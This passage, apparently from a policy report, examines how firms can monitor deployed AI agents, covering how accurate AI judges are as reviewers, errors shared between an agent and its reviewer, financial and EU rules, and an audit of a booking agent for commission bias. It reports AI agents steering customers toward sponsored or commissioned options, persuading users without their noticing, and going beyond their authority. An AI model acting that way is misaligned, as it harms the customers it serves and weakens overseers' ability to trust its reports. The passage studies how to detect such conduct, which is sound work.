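An AI model could read all 60,000 bookings, which would remove the sampling problem if its judgments were reliable. AI judges have improved, but their judgments still need correcting. In Lù and colleagues' tests, no AI judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each judge called successful had failed. In a newer test, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), AI judges misclassified between 9% and 24% of 931 runs by phone-operating agents. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), GPT 5.6-Terra agreed with people about whether an agent had noticed an earlier error in 92.2% of 245 runs, but a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed in 78%.

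Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer when errors are rare. If an agent gets 2% of bookings wrong, a reviewer that passes every booking is 98% accurate but catches no errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how often a reviewer accepts the agent's errors.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, did this for several AI reviewers on 140 runs that people had judged:

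| AI reviewer | Failed runs it caught | Successful runs it passed |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's, original model | 55% | 76% |
| WebVoyager's, with GPT-5.2 | 90% | 56% |
| WebJudge, original model | 78% | 67% |
| WebJudge, with GPT-5.2 | 93% | 43% |
| The team's own, with GPT-5.2 | 99% | 68% |

Upgrading the older reviewers to a stronger model mainly made them stricter. The team's own reviewer, which writes criteria for each task and looks for evidence on each one, caught failures better but still rejected about a third of the good runs. At that rate, it would flag almost 19,000 correct hotel bookings a quarter. Bookings are simpler than many of the web tasks in the test, so the reviewer would probably do better on them, but the company should measure its performance on bookings before relying on it.

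It did help human reviewers, though. In a separate test, they changed about 17% of their verdicts after reading its reasoning, nearly always because the reasoning described a failure they had missed. Some may have deferred to it too readily.

AI reviewers can also be far too strict. In *PROBE* (2026), an AI judge checking whether agents had followed company policies reported violations in 77% of cases, while people found them in 20%. The published counts imply a sensitivity of about 90% and a specificity of about 27%. The denominator of the correction formula is then only 0.17, so any error in the observed rate becomes about six times larger in the corrected rate.

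Ordinary code is often better than an AI judge at checking precise conditions. In *OpenComputer* (2026), programs that inspected the final state of an application matched people's verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, compared with 95 for an AI judge. Code can be too rigid, and the rule-based checks that Lù and colleagues tested correctly identified only 56% of successful runs. But a program can easily compare every hotel confirmation with the terms the customer approved. The company can then reserve human checks for questions of judgment, such as whether the agent should have offered a different hotel.

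### An AI reviewer that flagged nothing

Zhang and colleagues studied a food-ordering agent that was already in use and had a built-in AI judge. In one batch, the automatic pass-or-fail check based on the company's testing software caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people found. In another batch of 100 conversations, it flagged nothing, while people found 23 defects. The correction formula is useless when the check flags nothing, because it then gives an estimate of zero or less whatever the true rate is.

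The AI judge had detected many of the problems, and its notes described suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Most of these notes were about faults in the shopping cart or in how the agent confirmed orders, but the judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed nearly all of them under brand voice. The pass-or-fail check didn't use the scores and was based only on crashes and a few fixed rules. This was one company's system, and the test conversations deliberately included many difficult cases, but other companies could easily make the same design mistake. A company can test for it by planting known errors and checking whether they are reported to someone who can act on them.

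### When the agent and the reviewer share a blind spot

An AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

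Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the share is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims would get past both. Using one method of reading models' internal states, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Those correlations would raise the share to 9.8% and 8.2%, respectively. In their tests, choosing a reviewer from another developer had a small and inconsistent benefit. Choosing a more accurate reviewer may help more than choosing one that differs more from the model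 it checks.

Adding reviewers has limited value for the same reason. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so by the effective sample size formula, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all have been wrong together. Neither study tested agents at work, where the overlap in errors could be larger or smaller.

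The evidence that models favour their own family is mixed. All four AI judges in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) favoured their own family when rating customer-service agents. Compared with a GPT judge, a Claude judge in *GAUGE* (2026) favoured Claude agents by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, but this did not change the agents' ranking. Wang and colleagues found no systematic favouritism, and one of their judges was harsher on its own family's failures. Shared blind spots seem more serious, since a reviewer can have them without favouring anyone.

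The company should also measure its AI reviewer's accuracy again whenever the agent's model changes. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), one model judged two others' answers to the same biology questions. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is the denominator of the correction formula, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using one model's calibration for both can make the worse model look better.

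### Using an AI reviewer to choose what people check

The company can avoid most of these problems by using the AI reviewer to sort bookings and people to estimate the error rate. Suppose the AI reviewer flags 3,000 of the 60,000 bookings. People check a random 500 of those and find errors in 150, then check a random 2,500 of the other 57,000 and find errors in 10. Scaling each sample up to the size of its group gives an estimated 900 errors among the flagged bookings and 228 among the rest, for an overall rate of 1.9%.

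The margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for 3,000 checks chosen without the AI reviewer's help. This estimate doesn't require knowing the AI reviewer's sensitivity or specificity. A poor AI reviewer would make the estimate less precise but would not bias it, if the people checking the bookings judge them correctly.

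## What do current rules ask of firms that run AI agents?

As of December 2026, US brokers are legally required to supervise the work of any AI agent they run, because their duty to supervise covers all of their business, whatever tools they use. The EU's AI-specific monitoring duties cover only high-risk uses and do not start until December 2027. Most of what regulators and legislators have published specifically about agents is advice, consultations or drafts.

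| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it would have firms do |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Binding on US brokers | Supervise the business under written procedures and review it every year |
| FINRA's notices and annual reports on AI | Advice | Consider limiting agents' access, logging their actions and naming who can shut them down |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Law, but not yet applicable | Deployers monitor high-risk systems, report problems and suspend use if necessary |
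| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Law, but not yet applicable | Providers collect and analyse data on how high-risk systems perform in use |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary | Limit agents' powers, keep people accountable, test and monitor |
| Financial Stability Board consultation | Consultation | Nothing yet |
| AI AGENT Act | Discussion draft of a US bill | Serve the user faithfully and keep real-time records |

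### FINRA's supervision rule

FINRA Rule 3110 requires every broker to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's rules. Like best execution, this is a duty of diligence. A firm with a good system does not breach Rule 3110 just because an employee breaks a rule, but a firm with a poor system can be in breach before anything goes wrong.

FINRA's *3110. Supervision* sets out what the system must include:

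- written procedures for each type of business the firm does
- review of all securities transactions by a registered principal, a manager whom FINRA has qualified to supervise, with a written record of the review
- review of customers' complaints and of relevant emails and letters
- a process for spotting trades that may involve insider dealing or manipulation, and a prompt investigation of each one
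- a review of the whole business at least once a year

Supervisors must not supervise their own work, and their pay and jobs must not depend on the people they supervise. A firm too small to meet these requirements must document why.

A firm with millions of trades may be unable to review "all" transactions in detail, so paragraph .05 of the rule lets a firm skip the detailed review of each one if it has a reasonably designed system for finding the areas with the most violations and the greatest risk. A broker could review an agent's work using the sampling methods from the previous section, with extra checks on the riskiest actions.

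Some actions require more than reviewing a sample. Whenever a firm changes a customer's address or investment objectives, its procedures must include a way to confirm the change with the customer, notify the customer or follow up, and the firm must be able to document it. This is a kind of review of each change in which the customer does much of the checking. If an agent changed the wrong account, the account's owner would get an unexpected notice and could complain.

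The rule also sets a minimum standard for reviewing correspondence, under which "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." The firm must record who reviewed which message, when, and what it did about any significant problem.

Much of Rule 3110 is written for work done by people. It requires the firm to supervise each "associated person," a term for brokers' staff that does not fit software. But the firm's written procedures must also cover its types of business, so the firm must still supervise work that it moves from an employee to an AI agent, and it keeps final responsibility.

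FINRA's *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), a notice to brokers, confirms that the rule applies to AI. It describes FINRA's rules as technology neutral and applies them to generative AI as to any other tool, whether the broker built the tool, bought it or acquired it as a feature of another product. If a vendor adds an AI assistant to a broker's email software, for example, the broker has to consider how to supervise it. Under the notice, firms should evaluate such tools before deploying them, but it creates no new duties.

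A firm may also use AI to do some of the supervising, such as reading employees' emails. The 2024 notice said that such firms' procedures "should address" model risk management, privacy, reliability and accuracy. Eighteen months later, FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) said only that procedures "may consider" the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy. The change may mean little, because neither document creates a duty, but neither specifies the minimum for an AI reviewer.

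### What FINRA's annual reports say about agents

FINRA's annual report describes problems its staff have seen and practices that firms might copy. The 2026 edition added a section on generative AI, with a page on agents. It warns that an agent may act without human approval, go beyond the authority its user meant to give it, or disclose sensitive data. A general-purpose agent may lack the specialist knowledge a task needs, and one trained towards a badly chosen goal may make decisions that hurt investors. Long chains of steps can make a result hard to trace or explain, and so hard to audit.

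The report suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, when to involve a person, and how to track and restrict what the agent does. For generative AI in general, it mentions storing prompt and output logs and tracking which model version the firm used and when.

In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, described six types of agent that brokers were beginning to explore. They range from agents that answer questions to agents that devise and carry out trading strategies. Ruppert warned that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision relies on.

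FINRA published its 2027 report on 7 December 2026. A quarter of brokers have now told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). Presumably far fewer run agents, because the 25% includes firms that only use AI to summarise documents, the most common use according to the 2026 report. But the figure is self-reported, and some firms may not realise that a vendor's product contains generative AI.

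The new report is more specific about agents. It warns that they can drift beyond their intended scope and that one invented fact can lead to further errors, and that "limited auditability" may compound the risks. As Almazora summarises them, the suggested safeguards are:

- narrow access to the firm's systems
- no access to systems for trading, making payments or modifying accounts
- detailed logs of the agent's activity
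- clear authority to shut the agent down

Keeping agents away from trading and payments would prevent many of the worst mistakes, including some that a later review could record but not undo. It would also rule out the trading agents that Ruppert described. FINRA presumably does not intend a ban, since it is separately asking brokers whether they use AI to route or execute orders. Shutdown authority is easy to underrate. Many firms could switch an agent off, but an employee who notices a problem on a Saturday needs to know who may do so without first persuading the department that relies on it.

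In its 2026 report, FINRA tells readers not to infer that it requires any practice beyond existing rules. Yet InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) described clear limits on authority and strong logging as "emerging as baseline expectations," while noting that no formal rule changes had appeared. Both descriptions can be right, because an examiner deciding whether a supervisory system was reasonably designed needs something to compare it with, and FINRA's list of good practices is an obvious choice. A broker that let an agent move customers' money without logging its actions would have trouble showing that its supervisory system was reasonably designed.

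Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC's chairman for the agency's view of brokerage and investment advice provided through AI agents. They raised brokers' responsibilities and AI developers' accountability. FINRA Rule 3110 addresses brokers' responsibilities, but FINRA has no authority over developers that are not its members.

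US banks have less specific guidance to work from, since their regulators left agents out of the revised guidance on model risk.

### The EU's monitoring duties

The EU AI Act divides the work of monitoring a high-risk system between the deployer and the provider.

Article 26 requires deployers to use the system according to the provider's instructions, monitor its operation, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Deployers must also report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider. These duties add to the requirement to keep logs. Banks and other financial firms can meet the monitoring duty by following existing EU rules on their internal governance.

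Article 72 requires providers to carry out post-market monitoring, which means tracking how a product performs after its release. They must have a written plan, and must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the act's requirements.

Involving both deployers and providers can reveal problems that a single deployer would miss. Suppose 200 employers use the same recruitment agent, and each notices that it has rejected two or three strong applicants over 50. Any one employer could attribute this to chance, but a provider that heard from all 200 would see about 500 such rejections and should investigate. However, deployers must inform providers only "where relevant," and Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide. If most of the employers sent nothing, the provider might never see the pattern.

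Articles 26 and 72 are also less precise than the best execution rule. They set no equivalent of its quarterly deadline for reviewing results, and they do not require anyone to compare the system with an available alternative. A provider could show that its recruitment agent still met the act's requirements without finding out whether a rival's agent made half as many mistakes.

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed them, along with the logging duties, to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, eight of the act's bans, including one on harmful manipulation, took effect in February 2025, and a ninth follows in December 2026. The bans apply to agents and other AI systems.

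### Is a general-purpose agent high-risk?

The AI Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose and hardly at all by how independently they act. The European Commission gives sorting job applications, scoring exams and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses. A fairly simple AI program that ranks job applicants is therefore likely to be high-risk, while an agent that can empty a company's bank account may not be. Articles 26 and 72 would probably not apply to the hotel and refund agents in the earlier examples, even after December 2027.

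A system's intended purpose depends largely on how its provider describes it in the instructions, marketing and technical documents. Suppose a developer sells an office agent for booking travel, filing expenses and drafting emails, none of which is a high-risk use. An employer then tells the agent to read 400 job applications and choose 20 people to interview.

Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk legally becomes its provider. The employer would then take on a provider's duties, including post-market monitoring, for an agent it did not build and whose model it may be unable to inspect. The original developer would normally have to cooperate and share information. But that obligation does not apply if the developer clearly specified that the agent is not to be changed into a high-risk system, which it could do in one sentence of the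 terms of use.

The answer is less clear if the developer advertises the agent as able to do "any office task." That description seems to include hiring, which would be a reason to treat the agent as high-risk from the start, but the developer could reply that it never intended that use. An agent can also perform a listed use without anyone choosing it. For example, a manager might ask an agent to clear an inbox, and the agent might reject a job applicant while doing so. The employer may not know that this happened.

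Classifying systems by purpose works reasonably well for a product that does one job. For agents, it would make more sense to also consider what they have permission to do. The OCC's new framework for bank examiners takes a similar approach, basing controls on the harm a failure could cause.

### Singapore and the Financial Stability Board

Singapore's government published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026, a few months before the international meeting there that produced ten principles on managing agents. The framework covers agents in any industry, including those run by the travel company that the EU's monitoring duties leave out.

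The guidance has four aims. Firms should assess and limit the risks before they deploy an agent, for example by restricting the tools and data it can use. They should make people meaningfully accountable, which includes deciding where the agent must stop for approval, such as before a payment or another action that is hard to reverse. They should use technical controls, test the agent before release and monitor it afterwards. They should also give users the information and training to use the agent responsibly.

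The framework also notes that people tend to approve an automated system's proposals too readily after it has worked well for a while. Without that warning, a firm could add an approval button and consider the agent supervised. The framework is voluntary, so a firm would face no penalty for ignoring it, but it would still be responsible under ordinary law for what its agent did.

In 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies, consulted on AI in finance. Its recommendations do not bind firms and take effect only where national authorities write them into their own rules or use them in supervision.

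### Senator Warner's draft bill

US Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) calls it the first draft federal law to deal with the power of agentic AI. Goodman is a law professor and was the lead author of a US government report on AI accountability.

The draft covers agents that represent a consumer on an online platform with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers. The platform would have to let customers use an agent of their choice. An Amazon customer, for example, could have an independent agent do the shopping. Amazon's own assistant, Alexa, would have to act in the customer's interests and not Amazon's. The draft would not cover a shop's refund agent, since that agent works for the shop.

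Firms that provide such agents would have to register them with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The agents would have to protect users' data, keep real-time records of what they do and make those records available to the user. They could not pass on their authority to another agent without the user's express permission. They also could not benefit themselves at the user's expense, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations.

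As Goodman summarises it, the ban on acting against the user's directions looks more like an outcome duty than a diligence duty. If a customer asks for free cancellation and the agent books a room without it, it has acted against the customer's directions, however carefully its provider tested it. Real-time records would make such mistakes easier to prove. But Goodman lists no duty for the provider to review its agent's results periodically, so a small, consistent bias towards expensive hotels could go unnoticed if no single booking broke an instruction.

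Certification by independent bodies recognised by the FTC would soften the duty. In any later legal action, a court would presume that a certified agent had complied unless the other side showed otherwise. This would protect providers less than a safe harbour, since an injured user could still win. It shares a weakness with safe harbours, though, because a provider would gain most of the protection by satisfying the certifier. How well certification worked would depend largely on who paid the certifiers and who checked their work, as it does with the auditors of AI developers.

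Goodman doubts that the technology is ready, partly because an agent's explanations of its own actions are unreliable. This makes breaches of the duty of loyalty hard to detect. If an agent buys a more expensive brand from the platform's own range, it may have misjudged how much the customer cared about quality or it may have been favouring the platform, and the purchase alone doesn't show which. A review of thousands of purchases might, because innocent mistakes should not consistently favour the platform.

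Goodman also questions whether the FTC is independent enough to run a registration system, now that the Supreme Court has upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. The text is a discussion draft, so it has no legal force.

### Do firms already monitor their AI systems?

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to find out how often firms do the kind of monitoring these rules call for. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. They kept 480 from 2020 to 2026, excluding scams, misinformation and copyright disputes, among other things. The incidents involve many kinds of AI systems, not only agents.

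A program then searched the reports for evidence of compliance with the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. In 77.1% of the incidents, it found no evidence of the post-market monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires. Mumtaz and colleagues describe these incidents as non-compliant.

None of them can have breached Article 72, because its duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. After that, they will apply only to high-risk systems within the act's scope, whereas the database covers the whole world. NIST's framework is voluntary, so firms cannot breach it either. The 77.1% is better understood as a rough measure of how often public reports mention something like monitoring.

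News stories are a poor measure of whether companies monitor their AI systems. A reporter covering a chatbot that gave a customer bad advice has little reason to mention whether the company checked a sample of conversations every month, and the company may not have told the reporter. The AI Act will not change this much, because a provider's monitoring plan belongs in its technical documentation, which it keeps for the authorities and does not have to publish. A provider could therefore comply fully while leaving almost no public record of its monitoring.

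The database probably also misses cases where monitoring worked. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 failures happen at firms that monitor their systems and 1,000 at firms that do not. The firms that monitor catch most problems early, so only 50 of their failures become public, compared with 200 at the other firms. If reporters mention the monitoring in 10 of those 50 cases, 240 of the 250 public incidents, or 96%, will show no evidence of it, even though half of all the failures happened at firms that monitor.

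The study's program rated incidents as at least partly compliant with the AI Act in 87.5% of cases where firms found the incident through their own monitoring, compared with 5.3% of cases where outsiders found it. Firms found only 24 of the 480 incidents themselves, so the 87.5% represents 21 cases.

Some of this difference comes from the scoring method. To judge whether a firm had met Article 72, the program looked for words about monitoring and checked how the incident came to light. Incidents that a firm's own monitoring had detected therefore began with evidence of monitoring, almost by definition. The gap was much smaller under the NIST framework, at 95.8% against 58.1%, where the score also took account of other factors, such as whether the firm withdrew the system. Mumtaz and colleagues add that firms with internal monitoring may simply be better run, and that the database probably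 leaves out many incidents that firms resolved privately.

GDPR is the only one of the three that was binding throughout the period. It applied to 219 of the incidents, and in 92.2% of those the study found too little evidence to tell whether anyone had complied. The same conclusion seems right for most of the AI Act cases. The program mainly recorded insufficient evidence when data protection was not mentioned, but often recorded non-compliance when monitoring was not mentioned.

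In the study's public sample, outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers exposed 95% of the failures. Firms withdrew or suspended the system in 57.5% of cases, typically after the harm had happened and under outside pressure. Only someone with the power to demand a firm's internal records could learn whether it had been monitoring its system before the failure. EU authorities will have that power over high-risk systems once the postponed duties apply.

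## How would a best-execution style review of an AI agent work?

The best execution rule requires brokers to compare their trade execution with available alternatives. The EU's monitoring duties, once they start, will not require anyone to make that comparison for an AI agent. Most of the rule would transfer to agents without much trouble, but the comparison would be hard because finished tasks have no published benchmark like the best public price for a share.

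Agents create the same temptation as stock orders, because outsiders will pay to influence where customers' money goes. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT advertising was bringing in $1 billion a year by the end of August 2026, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026). Online travel companies earn higher commission rates from some hotels than others, so a booking agent can make its deployer more money by recommending a worse room.

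### Which parts of the duty transfer

The closest equivalent to a broker's duty for AI agents is in UK guidance, the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). Under this guidance, a firm is as responsible for its agent's actions as it would be for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. The firm should regularly check that the agent delivers the right results, involve a person in the checking, and fix problems quickly. The guidance explains existing consumer law, and a firm that breaks that law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. But the guidance sets no timetable for the checks and includes no instruction to compare the agent with anything else.

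Other proposals supply some of what is missing. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, argues for a legal duty of loyalty for firms that build or deploy agents. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) offers a way to measure whether commission changes a travel agent's recommendations. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) proposes that an agent's service should never be worse than a chosen reference service.

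In the table below, "extension" marks an inference from the broker's rule that does not come from any of these proposals.

| Broker's duty | Equivalent for a deployer | Already proposed for agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Use reasonable diligence | Take reasonable care to get customers a good result, without guaranteeing one | Yes, in substance, by the CMA |
| Review results by security and type of order | Review results by type of task, such as simple stays and group bookings | Extension |
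| Compare with venues the broker does not use | Compare with models, suppliers and methods the deployer does not use | Partly. Liu compares an agent's sales message with a neutral one. Looking at unused suppliers is an extension |
| Change the routing or justify keeping it | Fix a material shortfall or record the reason for leaving it | Partly. The CMA wants quick fixes. The written justification is an extension |
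| Keep the duty when another firm executes the order | Keep the duty when a vendor supplies the model | Yes, by the CMA |
| Review every order the broker fills itself, and often large orders too | Check every action in which the deployer has a conflict of interest, and every large or irreversible one | Partly. Genasci Smith and colleagues want the user's consent before some high-stakes actions. The check for conflicts is an extension |

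*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) compares an agent that must serve its user's best interests with a child's guardian, whom few people expect to be perfect.

The standard of care also has to fit the agent's job. A travel company's customers reasonably expect its agent to look for a good room on their behalf. A shop's refund agent works for the shop, and customers don't generally expect it to look for reasons to pay out. The shop should check that the agent applies the returns policy and consumer law correctly, even when doing so costs the shop money.

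### One quarter of hotel bookings

The travel company's agent handles 48,000 simple hotel stays a quarter. Suppose that the company keeps the search results for each one, and that some partner hotels pay it $10 for every booking. (All the figures in this example are invented.) At the end of the quarter, a program goes through the log and finds the cheapest offer that met all of each customer's conditions. The agent's choices cost $2 more than that on average, which seems harmless until the company separates the bookings that earned commission:

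| Bookings | Number | Average cost above the best matching offer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner pays commission | 9,600 | $6 | $57,600 |
| No commission | 38,400 | $1 | $38,400 |
| All simple stays | 48,000 | $2 | $96,000 |

The $6 is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the agent favours partners. Partner hotels might be mostly in expensive cities, where the gaps between offers are larger, so the company should compare bookings in the same city and price range. Suppose the difference between the two groups shrinks from $5 to $4.

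The more expensive rooms might also be better. Two reviewers who do not know which hotels pay commission could take 300 partner bookings for which a cheaper match existed, compare the two rooms in each case, and judge which better suited the request. If they prefer the cheaper room in 200 cases, higher quality does not explain most of the price difference.

Next, the company has to find out whether the commission is the cause. It picks 2,000 saved requests at random and runs the agent on each twice, using the saved search results. The first run uses the live system's setup. In the second, the company removes every trace of the commission from the agent's instructions, the hotel data and the order of the results.

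Suppose the agent picks a partner hotel 400 times in the first run, when it can see the commission, and 280 times in the second, when it cannot. On 150 requests it picks a partner only in the first run, and on 30 only in the second. The agent's ordinary randomness should produce about as many switches in one direction as in the other, so a split of 150 to 30 is far too uneven to be chance. The average price also falls by 90 cents a booking when the commission is hidden.

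Across the quarter, the commission therefore moved about 2,880 bookings to partners, which cost customers about $43,200 and earned the company $28,800. The company could not defend the arrangement by saying that commission keeps its fees low, because customers would still be worse off if it passed all the extra commission on to them.

So far the company has looked only at hotels its own supplier offered, which was Folio's mistake. It can't correct this from the log, because nobody can look up what a rival supplier would have charged last month. The company needs to send 500 randomly chosen requests to a rival supplier as they arrive. Suppose the rival's best matching rooms are $3 cheaper on average. If the price difference typically varies by $20 from one request to the next, chance would shift the average by only about 90 cents, so the $3 difference is probably real.

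The reviewers should also read the agent's instructions. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem* recommends reviewing both an agent's mandate and how the agent carries it out. An agent that favors partners may be faithfully following a prompt that tells it to prefer them when offers are similar, in which case the fault lies with whoever wrote the prompt. FINRA's *Customer Order Handling* lists a similar failing that its examiners see at brokers, routing logic that is not based on execution quality.

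The company then has three decisions to make:

- Partner bookings. It should change these, because it has no good reason for the extra cost. It could hide the commission from the agent and repeat the 2,000 replays to confirm that the bias has gone.
- Other bookings. It might justify the $1 gap if customers asked for a central location and the agent tended to choose the more central of two matching hotels. It would need to record the evidence.
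- The rival supplier. It should connect to the rival or explain why not. A good explanation would be that the rival's hotels often fail to honour bookings.

Another possible fix is to make the agent compare options before it recommends one. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave AI models a choice between two flights, the more expensive of which came from a sponsor. Ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, this fell to 1.0%. The request came from the user in this experiment, so a company that put it in its own instructions to the agent would have to test whether it worked as well.

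FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-23* warns brokers that disclosing payments for orders does not excuse them from best execution. Likewise, telling customers about the commission should not excuse an agent from best execution.

As long as partners pay commission, the company should also check each partner booking individually, since there are only about 105 a day. Before the agent books, a program can compare the booking with the saved offers and show the customer any cheaper match.

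### What to use instead of a best public price

The best matching offer is a workable benchmark for simple hotel stays because customers state their conditions and every room has a price, but it leaves out anything the customer forgot to mention. Many other tasks, such as answering a complaint, have no price.

Bonds are a better model for this problem than shares because bonds often have no public quotes. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-46* accepts that a firm can sometimes work out a bond's price from similar bonds. It also warns that a price displayed on a trading platform may not be the best one, especially if the bond seldom trades. Brokers in these markets still owe best execution, so a duty of this kind can work with estimated benchmarks. The comparison is less exact for an agent that books hotels, because the right hotel depends on the guest, whereas a bond makes the same payments to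 any owner.

Liu calls the EU's best execution rule the closest regulatory precedent for measuring commission bias, but says its measurement methods do not transfer to travel recommendations. That is true of quotes and price improvement but less true of the rest of the duty, because a company does not need a public quote to separate its results by task, look at a rival supplier, or explain why it kept a bad arrangement.

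The company could give the same logged request to a different AI model and compare the choices. This is cheap enough to do thousands of times, but the second model may have the same weakness. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models by telling them that certain airlines were sponsors and encouraging them to favour those airlines. More than half the time, 18 of them recommended a sponsored flight that cost nearly twice as much. If the company copied its agent's whole prompt into the second model, the two might agree because both were given the same encouragement to favour a sponsor.

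Removing the hint solves only part of the problem. Saved web pages still contain nudges, which are website features, such as preselected options, that steer people's choices. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) found that six leading models from three providers were all susceptible to them. A second model is also limited to what the agent searched for, so if the agent never looked at hotels across the river, the log contains no prices for them.

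Errors in the software that runs the comparison can also distort the result. In an early version of their test, Maier and colleagues set the AI judge's output limit too low. The judge used it up on hidden reasoning and returned blank answers, which the software recorded as unclear. The test measured a sponsored recommendation rate of 4.7%, when the earlier research implied about 65%. A deployer could make the same mistake and conclude that its agent was fair, so it should plant some biased choices in the data to check whether the review finds them.

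Running the previous version of the agent beside the new one shows whether an update made things worse, but not whether both versions are poor. If both favoured partners equally, for example, the new one would pass.

The old version may not be available either. Maier and colleagues could access only two of the four OpenAI models that Wu and colleagues studied. One of these, GPT-4o, recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of the new trials, while the original results implied about 71%. Maier and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the name "GPT-4o" covers several versions with different safety training. A deployer using last quarter's agent as a benchmark should therefore save its choices rather than rely on rerunning it.

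One benchmark is the choice a skilled person would make. Skilled people are better than any other benchmark at working out what a customer meant. An experienced travel agent, for example, can tell that a customer who mentions a baby probably doesn't want a room above a nightclub. But people are slow, disagree with each other, and cannot compare hundreds of offers as thoroughly as software can. The reviewer should work from the saved offers, since prices will have changed, and should not know which hotels pay commission.

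The customer's later verdict can include things that nobody else knows, such as whether the room was noisy, but customers are much worse at noticing that someone steered them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose a book. Of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top.

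Fewer than a quarter of the people who used that chatbot noticed any bias. Chat users were more satisfied than search users, and about as likely as search users to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After the researchers revealed the trick, the share who wanted to keep the book fell by only about five percentage points.

These customers may have been right to be content, because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse than the others on average. But a hotel that costs $15 more than an equally good one leaves the customer worse off, and a satisfaction survey would probably miss that. Liu points out that sales figures have the same flaw, because bookings rise whether the agent finds better matches or is just more persuasive.

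The hotel example runs the same agent with and without the commission, a method adapted from Liu. Liu had one AI model write sales messages for travel packages and another play the traveller. Each traveller considered the same package twice, once with a message from a model that knew about the commission and once with a plain factual description. Across 143 pairs, one model playing the traveller accepted 11 more offers with the sales message than with the plain description, or 7.7 more per 100. A different model in the same role accepted 3.5 more per 100.

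Those rates come from simulated travellers in borderline cases, which Liu deliberately chose so that a message could tip the decision, so they do not describe real customers. The plain description also differs from the sales message in style, so some of the effect may come from lively writing rather than the commission. A cleaner test removes the commission and leaves the rest of the agent unchanged. This benchmark can reveal bias but not incompetence, because an agent that is equally bad at finding cheap rooms with and without the commission would pass.

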